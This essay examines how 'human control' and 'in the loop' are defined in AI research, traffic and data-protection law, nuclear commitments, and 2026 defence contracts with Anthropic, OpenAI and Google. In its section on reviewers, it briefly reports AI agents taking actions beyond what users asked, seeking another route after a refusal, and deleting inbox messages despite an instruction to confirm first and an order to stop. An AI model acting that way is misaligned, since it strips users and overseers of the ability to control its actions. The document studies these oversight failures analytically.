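Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a tool from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their scheme the human is the oracle. A query is "real" if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The person may also be able to halt the machine, but a halt produces no output and so doesn't count as one of them. This gives three types of arrangement:

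- In trivial monitoring, the machine makes queries but none of them is real. The person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and then stops, with the person's answer as its output.
- In involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, and nobody fixes the maximum number in advance.

They illustrate the types with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it offers a driver one route, which she can take or ignore. In endpoint action, she chooses from several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient. In involved interaction, she tells it she wants to visit a sibling, and it asks when she is travelling and what she needs to bring. It may then suggest a train or a different day.

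The drone's request was trivial monitoring. Approval and silence led to the same strike, and a rejection would have halted it. "Trivial" is a technical term here, since a halt could have saved six lives, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring may be crucial for safety. The two schemes give different results for some variations on the drone:

| How the drone is set up | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
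|---|---|---|
| It fires unless the operator rejects the strike in time | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| It waits, and fires only if she approves | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| It waits for her to choose one of several strike plans | In the loop | Endpoint action |
| It asks her about the target and surroundings, for as many rounds as necessary, before it settles on a plan | In the loop | Involved interaction |

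Baum and Laux separate the first two rows, which differ in whether people die when the operator hesitates. Anyone worried about accidents through inaction needs this distinction. Chiodo and colleagues group those two rows together because in both the operator can only accept the drone's plan or stop it. They separate the last three rows, which Baum and Laux treat alike, because the operator's influence over the plan increases with each row. That distinction is necessary for anyone who wants the operator's judgement to shape the attack.

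Neither scheme measures how long the operator has to act. Baum and Laux distinguish intervening before a decision takes effect from intervening afterwards, but three seconds and three hours can both count as "before". An oracle answers instantly by definition. Yet delay alone can cause an operator with full authority to fail, as in the cruise control example. Chiodo and colleagues deal with time in a separate list of failures, including short reaction times, late warnings and fatigue. They also point out that, for a computer, twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one question with 2²⁰ options. A person who can answer twenty questions still cannot compare 1,048,576 options.

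They recommend involved interaction where possible, because it gives the person more chances to notice and correct problems. But they argue that it has an unavoidable drawback. After a long exchange in which each side's answer influenced the other's next question, it may be impossible to work out whose contribution caused a failure, even from a complete log.

### Do reviewers stop mistakes?

Doubts about human supervisors are older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. According to Chiodo and colleagues, he concluded that such policies generally failed to fix the algorithms' flaws while making the use of those algorithms seem legitimate.

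In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left the review to an AI model. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

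In the group with rules, 148 of the excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them after a person approved them. This group set 140 rules at four per person, which implies 35 people and 245 excessive actions, so about 60% went ahead. People who reviewed every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That implies about 40% still went ahead in their group, compared with about 46% under the AI reviewer.

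Human review stopped roughly three in five excessive actions, but a person was in the loop for the rest and approved them. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, because a user may like an extra action once she sees it, and nobody's real money or files were at risk. People can also avoid using control they have. The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was already at work.

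Reports from real use suggest why people approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted without individual approval. Some users switch off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file. The study covers only cases of damage, so it can't show how often a reviewer prevented it.

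Software practitioners described the same problem in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey. They stopped checking the agent's information because they were short of time, tired or had too much to check. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a user refuses permission. The refusal may therefore block one route to a result without preventing it.

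*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a larger experiment, randomly assigned 2,784 participants to different versions of a task that involved checking AI-generated suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions, probably because each error they found meant more work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that a person checks every suggestion, but let through very different numbers of errors.

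Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a case in which a lawyer filed invented precedents and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. It also cites clinical summaries in which language models invented material in 1.47% of cases and omitted it in 3.45%. Errors this rare are easy to miss one at a time but add up over thousands of documents. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that omissions are harder to catch. A reviewer can look up a suspicious precedent, but nothing in a document points to one that is missing. To find it, she would have to redo the work that the software was supposed to save her.

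*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), by contrast, argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three expert reviewers, who did not know how each study had been produced, assessed the results of 280 runs. The experiment counted it as a success if the human investigator detected a design flaw and refused to approve a study. This is a fair test of whether a person can contain an error, but it credits her for stopping bad work rather than for producing good work. She was also reviewing a whole study and had time to read it, which is very different from answering one permission request after another.

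*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so all these rates may differ in ordinary work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a collection of 695 real incidents, is broader but can't provide failure rates. It identifies twelve ways that interactions between people and agents fail, and finds all twelve at both autonomy levels it compares. What users could know, see, stop and undo depended on how someone had set up the system as well as on the model.

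### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

The standard example since then has been a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the official investigation:

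| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator looked down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the pedestrian, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her |
| 1.5 seconds | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The car warned the operator for the first time |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the wheel |

The operator had 0.2 seconds of warning, which is about as long as a person takes to react, so she could not have used it. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the operator to do. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but only the operator faced criminal liability.

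Elish's term fits this case only in part. The operator could have braked without a warning if they had been watching the road, as the job required. But Uber had designed that job around constant attention to a machine that seldom needed any, a weakness Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could spread liability among more parties. They draw a comparison with British cases in which workers fell ill after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the illness, so the judges divided the damages according to how much each employer had contributed to the risk.

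### When the short phrase is enough

Defenders of "in the loop" can say that the phrase is short, draws a real distinction, and identifies someone to hold responsible. They can also say that no phrase includes every detail. "Licensed driver" doesn't indicate how well a person drives, but it separates people who have passed a test from those who haven't. Popular Science makes a similar point about the weapons labels, which let lawmakers and campaigners treat different kinds of weapon differently even though autonomy is a matter of degree.

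"In the loop" marks a real distinction when it means that nothing can happen without a person's approval. Baum and Laux's definition of a gate states this meaning more exactly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. On any reasonable reading, that promise rules out a launch that goes ahead because nobody answered in time. The promise is valuable, though it doesn't cover how long the president would have to decide or how reliable the warnings would be.

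The defence fails when people use the phrase for a veto with a time limit, as with Trabucco's drone, or for a request for approval that comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when a system asks about an irreversible action it has already taken. Sometimes the software doesn't enforce human approval at all. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

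Responsibility is also one of the two functions *Society-in-the-Loop* gives the human, along with correcting misbehaviour. Someone who must answer for a mistake has a reason to prevent it, but she also needs the information, time and authority to do so. Without them, the threat of blame can't improve her decisions, and it may reduce the pressure on the people who could have fixed the system. An organisation can still name her as the person who must explain what happened, as long as it doesn't treat that as proof that she could have prevented it.

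A more serious objection is that human approval may be least reliable where people most want it. Michael Santoro, a management professor who writes for the Modern War Institute, gives the example of soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van. When a white van appears, an operator has seconds to decide and may know no more than the software does. Santoro argues that if she relies on consistent clues, such as how the van is moving, developers could build those clues into the software. If the situation is too new for the software, he sees little reason to expect better from one person under stress. He proposes that commanders decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

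His argument is strong for decisions that take seconds, but it doesn't apply to every approval. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received false alarms of a nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Leins and Kaspersen note that he had thirty minutes and understood the limits of the machine's analysis. His place in the loop was useful because he had time to think, knowledge that the warning system lacked, and the power to withhold the alert. This one success doesn't show how often people in his position would be right.

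## What happens when control words are written into laws and contracts?

When a law or contract uses the word "control", someone may have to decide what it requires of a particular driver, clerk or army. That person is sometimes a judge or regulator and sometimes a lawyer employed by the party that made the promise. Who decides has mattered in road traffic law, data protection, commitments about nuclear weapons and, since early 2026, contracts between AI companies and the US military.

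### Drivers who are "able to control" their vehicles

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has two rules on control. Article 8, like the 1949 Geneva Convention on road traffic, requires drivers to "at all times be able to control" their vehicles. Article 13 comes closer to requiring them to use that ability. It says drivers must have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre required of them.

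When manufacturers began to sell systems that steer and brake, governments had to decide whether drivers who relied on them were breaking these rules. The amendment that took effect in March 2016 accepts a system under both articles if it has an override or off switch, or if it meets international vehicle rules. An approved emergency brake therefore needs no off switch under the convention, but an unapproved lane-keeping system must let the driver override it or switch it off. Smith found it striking that the amendment wrote into law a driver's authority to disable equipment that may be there for safety, although the exception for approved systems limits that authority.

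The amendment assumed that a car has a driver but didn't settle whether someone with only a screen and a stop command could be one. In 2020, governments were still interpreting the conventions in three different ways. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, avoids the question of who counts as a driver by treating the requirement to have one as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so German approval doesn't entitle a car to drive itself in Belgium.

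The drafters also defined "dynamic control" as performing all the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle, including steering, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. This is the engineer's control loop. The word "dynamic" separates it from the driver's older duty to be "able to control" the vehicle, a phrase the drafters left undefined. The United States has ratified only the 1949 convention, so the argument over whether a power to intervene is enough still matters there.

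Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes more clearly between being able to control a vehicle and actually controlling it. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment rather than a person controls its motion, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A "user-in-charge" is someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. This person generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as for speeding, but keeps other duties such as insurance. The immunity ends if the car signals that the user-in-charge must take over and they have not done so by the end of a set transition period.

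The company that obtained authorisation for the vehicle is responsible to the regulator for how it drives. Some vehicles will need no user-in-charge. A licensed operator then has duties for the journey, and everyone inside is a passenger. The woman who read her book while her car drove across town would be a user-in-charge if the car had a wheel and pedals that she might have to use, but a passenger if it had only a screen. Her role under the Act therefore depends on the car, and no one has to decide in general terms whether she was "in control". Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have had little chance to test these definitions.

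### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

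The word "solely" causes difficulty because a bank could employ a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that the software had not decided alone. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. They said that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

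Drivers tested the point in a court case against Uber in Amsterdam. The company had closed their accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its decisions were not solely automated because a specialist team had reviewed them. A district court accepted this argument in 2021, but an appeal court sided with the drivers two years later, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Both courts knew that people had taken part, but they disagreed about whether those people had done enough.

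The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA's software. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A person at the bank might still sign the refusal, but only after the score had largely determined the result.

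The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated analysis of personal characteristics. The Act lets organisations automate more decisions than before but keeps tighter limits on those using sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must still be able to get human intervention and contest the result.

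Parliament gave ministers the power to specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as "meaningful" involvement, so the decision isn't left entirely to the companies that use the software. In its guidance on AI, most of which predates the Act, the data protection regulator also expects reviewers not to apply the software's recommendations routinely. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it up using all the available input data and any other relevant factors.

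Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

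| Rule | What must a reviewer be able to do? | What must the reviewer actually do? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the authorities interpret it | Change the decision | Consider all the relevant data |
| UK Act, with the regulator's guidance | Go against the recommendation | Weigh up the recommendation and other relevant factors |
| AI Act Article 14 | Understand the system, reject or reverse its output, and stop it | No particular step in most cases |

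The last row has an exception for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

A company that builds an override into its software can't assume that it has satisfied both Article 14 of the EU AI Act and data protection law. For example, an employer's software might reject 900 of 1,000 applicants. The recruiter has been trained and can open any rejected application and restore it to the shortlist, but she reads only the remaining 100. The software may well comply with Article 14, because it gives her everything she needs to oversee it. But the 900 rejected applicants could argue under data protection law that nobody was meaningfully involved in their rejections.

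### A human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. According to the Centre for Military Ethics, this is the only mention of a human in the loop in US Defense Department strategy and policy. In a joint paper that year, Britain, France and the United States instead promised "human control and involvement" for a similarly wide range of actions.

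The word "informing" extends the American promise beyond the president's order and its execution to the analysis that reaches the president, such as a report that missiles are on their way. But it is unclear what an analyst has to do to be "in" that loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Senate testimony from 2020 by General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then headed the command that warns of missile attacks on North America. He wanted some military systems to move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop" so that decisions could keep up with events. His testimony predates the promise and doesn't interpret it, but it shows why the choice of preposition matters in work like missile warning.

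DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. He also quotes a 2024 White House framework that restated the promise as a prohibition, barring agencies from using AI intended to "[r]emove a human 'in the loop'" for the same critical actions. Because the prohibition depends on intent, an agency that automated a warning system to save time, and left its analyst four seconds to object, could say that it had never intended to remove her.

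In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement had the advantage of including China, but it covers less than the 2022 promise. If software combined radar and satellite data and reported to the president that an attack had begun, without any analyst checking the result, that would probably break the 2022 promise, because the report would be critical to informing his decision. It would still be compatible with the 2024 statement, because the president would make the decision himself.

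No inspector or court can apply either text to a case like this. Each government interprets its own commitment, and secrecy makes it hard for others to check. The commitments still have some value, because an official who proposed a system that could launch on its own would have to explain why it didn't contradict whichever version of the government's public position the official chose. The disputed cases are those where a person remains involved but has little time or independent knowledge.

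### Anthropic's two limits

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the arrangement broke down. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract that made Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

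In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He did not rule out using them in future, and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that current AI models were too unreliable to power them. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

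The department saw the limits as a private company's attempt to gain power over the armed forces. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. When Anthropic let his deadline pass on 27 February, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control" company, applying the phrase to the developer rather than to its AI. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the department and "not a tech company".

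These statements were about two different relationships. Anthropic wanted a person to have some control over the weapon, while the government wanted control over its supplier. A government could have both by keeping full authority over its contractors and promising that a person would approve each attack. The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic should be able to insist on such a promise.

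They also disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. A department memo claimed that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote it, later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court treated this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions are partly right. Commanders can plan around a rule fixed in advance, but having to call the company during an operation would let it decide whether that use could go ahead.

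Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raised a separate concern that the meaning of "any lawful use" depends on how the current administration understands its obligations under international law. The department's lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether a use was lawful, so a supplier that accepts the phrase accepts the department's reading of the law, at least until someone successfully challenges it.

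### What the judges decided

The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations, in different courts, and got different results.

On 27 August 2026, the California court set aside the first designation. The statute covered the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the judge held that Anthropic did not fit this description. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The usage policy limited the department only by contract, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

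The second statute is broader. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington held by two votes to one that Anthropic, regardless of its motive, manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority's reason, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when it was supposed to.

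The courts' descriptions of Anthropic's power are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a company that cannot access a deployed model can still decide how to train the next one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the law because she thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

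On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not ruled as of 20 November.

The judges were asked about the government's powers over a supplier, retaliation and fair procedure, so neither court had to decide how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. But the majority's reasoning in Washington bears on Smith's 2016 worry that a preference for human authority would make it harder to have machines that restrain people. A model that refuses a commander's request is such a machine, and the majority accepted that its refusal could be a security risk. The government had reason to want equipment that works when soldiers need it, but the same reasoning could discourage suppliers from building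 in a limit that might prevent an unlawful attack.

### "Where policy requires human control"

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. The published contract language is narrower, prohibiting the system's use "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

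This clause forbids a use only if three things are true:

- The system directs the weapon "independently". If an officer approves each target that the software suggests, even after a few seconds' thought, the department can argue that the software isn't acting independently.
- The weapon is autonomous. Software that only advises the crew of an ordinary bomber falls outside the clause, although a separate part covers other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval.
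- Some law, regulation or department policy already requires human control in that case. The clause does not create such a requirement itself.

The third condition matters most. The department's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American officials have said they prefer "judgment" to "control". A department lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control, so the clause adds almost nothing. OpenAI could reply that courts avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect, and that both sides must have had the directive in mind because the next sentence of the contract cites it.

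Even if OpenAI is right about that, the department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI maintains that this wouldn't loosen the restriction, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that OpenAI appears to be wrong, based on the published language, a long line of Supreme Court decisions and a leading treatise on contracts. The contract's wording gives that conclusion some support, because the sentence about human control has no date, while the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023 is cited in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment.

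Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on running the models on cloud servers with its own safety software. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement excludes. This restriction is an obstacle for a weapon that has to work without a radio link, but a weaker one for a weapon that stays connected, because a distant server could send it targets. OpenAI also says that its security-cleared staff will be "in the loop". It describes them as engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems over time, but doesn't claim that they will approve attacks.

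Google confirmed a similar agreement for classified work a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive to refuse one, according to The Next Web. The contract provides that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to reporting by The Information quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

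Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection and applies even where no other rule requires human control. However, "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the clause doesn't define "appropriate". It's also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to both halves of the clause. If it does, the contract allows mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control. Elsewhere, the contract denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the government, using "control" to mean a supplier's power over its customer rather than a person's power over a weapon.

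Three hypothetical cases show how the restrictions differ. They don't account for the laws of war or any technical barriers, which might stop some of these uses anyway.

| Case | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's clause | Google's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model chooses a target and a drone attacks it without anyone's approval. No rule requires human control. | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Contrary to the clause, unless limits set in advance count as appropriate control |
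| A model suggests targets and an officer approves each one after ten seconds. | Probably allowed, because a person remains in the loop | Probably allowed, because the model isn't acting independently | Depends on whether ten seconds is appropriate |
| The department cancels a policy that had required human control, then lets the model direct the drone alone. | Forbidden | Forbidden on OpenAI's reading, but not on Howard and Versweyveld's | The same as in the first case |

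Anthropic's limit is clearest in the first and third cases because it doesn't depend on anyone else's policy. In the second case, it has the same weakness as "in the loop".

### Ability, object and moment

Readers of each of these texts have to work out whether people must actually exercise control or only be able to, what they control, and when.

| Text | Ability or exercise? | Control over what? | When? |
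|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 convention, Article 8 | Ability | The vehicle | At all times |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, user-in-charge | Ability, until the car hands over | The vehicle's motion | While the car drives itself |
| UK data law, "meaningful human involvement" | Exercise | A decision about a person | While taking the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly ability | The system and its outputs | While it is in use |
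| US nuclear promise of 2022 | Unclear | Actions that inform or carry out the president's decisions | At each critical action |
| Biden and Xi's statement | Unclear | The decision to use nuclear weapons | At the decision |
| OpenAI's clause | Depends on another rule | The direction of autonomous weapons | Depends on another rule |
| Google's clause | Unclear | Autonomous weapons, including target selection | Not stated |

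A text that fills every column can still lead to disputes. The 1968 convention specifies an ability, an object and a time, yet governments argued for years about what counts as controlling a car. Leaving a column empty doesn't make a text worthless, since a short statement that two rival nuclear powers can both accept may be more useful than a precise one that only one of them will sign.

### When somebody else supplies the content

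Vague terms have worked best where an outside body could make them more specific. The road convention's amendment refers to international vehicle rules, and engineers and officials have written specific numbers into those rules. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds after signalling the driver to take over before it starts to stop itself. The driver must also be able to take over by using the steering wheel. A manufacturer can test a car against these requirements without first defining "control" in general.

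Regulators and people who complained clarified the terms of data protection law more slowly. "Meaningful human involvement" is no more precise than "meaningful human control" over weapons, but a driver who loses his account can demand an explanation, take the company to court and have a judge examine what its reviewers did. Other companies then know that a symbolic review may not be enough. The process has drawbacks. The Uber drivers lost in one court before they won in another, and a company may not know in advance how much review will satisfy a judge.

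No comparable body has settled what "human control" means in the defence contracts. The people a weapon harms are not parties to the contracts, the work is classified, and the department interprets its own policies. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the department breached it, but it would first have to find out how the department was using its models. It says its cloud deployment will let it check this independently, which Anthropic could not do.

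The parties can still explain a disputed term themselves. On 2 March 2026, OpenAI and the department added language on domestic surveillance to their agreement. It records, "for the avoidance of doubt", the department's understanding that the limit covers deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The published additions do not similarly explain "human control".

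## What would it mean to describe the control system first?

Contracts and treaties often use "control" without explaining who can do what, or when. Smith's remedy is for writers to supply that information themselves. He thinks control is "more useful as a structure than as a standalone term", so anyone who uses the word should "first describe the control system they actually intend". The description has two parts:

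- the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs, so far as a human designer determines them;
- the authority of the human or computer agents, so far as the designer does not.

The first part is close to the engineer's idea of control and the second to the lawyer's. An AI agent needs a good deal of both. Cruise control needs mostly the first, because its designer settled everything except the speed, while an estate agent needs mostly the second, because nobody designs her thinking and the seller can only decide what she may do.

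### Driving standards without "control"

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, puts much of this into practice. It defines the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued it in 2014, and the April 2021 edition was still current in March 2026.

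J3016 strongly discourages writing that a driver or a system "has control", partly because "the driver does not have control" may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. It instead describes who performs the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of driving. It keeps "control" only in the names of two engineering functions, one for sideways motion and one for forward motion. For any other use, it recommends careful qualification and quotes Smith's proposal. Because J3016 takes the proposal from Smith, it is not independent support for the idea, but it does show that a large technical committee could work with it.

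The levels assign roles to the system and the person. At Levels 1 and 2, the system performs part of the driving task and a human driver does the rest. At Level 3, the system performs the whole task, but a person must be ready to take over if the system signals for it or the car has an obvious fault. At Level 4, the system deals with such failures itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder, though it may work only on certain roads or in certain weather. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a typical driver could.

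These roles answer questions that the phrase "in control" leaves open. Users of Level 3 and Level 4 systems "can take control", but only a Level 3 system should hand over driving at once when asked. A Level 4 system may delay the handover until the car has come out of a tight bend or left a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles.

In J3016, a role is what the designer expects of someone, whether or not they do it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. J3016 imposes no requirements, and a car's level does not indicate how safe the car is.

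The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected levels of autonomy altogether in 2012, as Smith notes. Its task force objected that levels focused designers on the computer rather than the people working with it, and that they implied a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone might land by itself but need a person to choose what to photograph. The task force wanted designers to record which tasks belong to people and which to the computer, at each phase of a mission and for everyone from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander.

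J3016 avoids part of this problem because a level applies to one feature while that feature is running. The same car can have a Level 2 system for motorways and a Level 4 system for parking. Calling the whole vehicle "a Level 4 car" hides that difference.

### Control, oversight and controllability

AI laws often require "oversight" alongside or instead of "control". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two. It uses "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. "Oversight" covers policy and governance, or review after the event. People use it mostly to find failures, repair the damage or create a reason to avoid future ones. On this view, a spending cap is control and a monthly audit is oversight. Oversight can prevent a failure only if someone can act on what it finds, so preventive oversight depends on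 control.

The line between control and oversight depends on where people draw the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, she oversees production, because the goods already exist when she sees them. If they are one system, she is in the loop and controls what leaves the factory. Managers have to choose between these descriptions, and Manheim and Homewood think the choice can affect how they run the factory. Two managers who disagree about whether the inspector has "control" may therefore only need to agree on where the system ends.

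Manheim and Homewood also provide a form for documenting each method of control or oversight. Its entries cover:

- the name of the method;
- its type, and when it operates;
- the risks it addresses;
- what people do;
- the conditions it depends on;
- how it can fail;
- how and when somebody will review it.

Unlike Smith's list, the entry on conditions covers the circumstances that a control arrangement depends on. A self-driving car may depend on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If parents start sending their children to school in it alone, the arrangement no longer works, even though nobody has altered the car.

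ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, focuses on what the machine must provide. An AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. These conditions resemble Kálmán's observability and controllability, but they describe features of a product and involve no matrix test.

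The specification defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent". A human intruder would therefore not count, although a control engineer would model the intruder and the owner in the same way. The specification doesn't settle who ought to be in charge. It also treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, since a supervisor can do little with a stop button that has no effect on the software.

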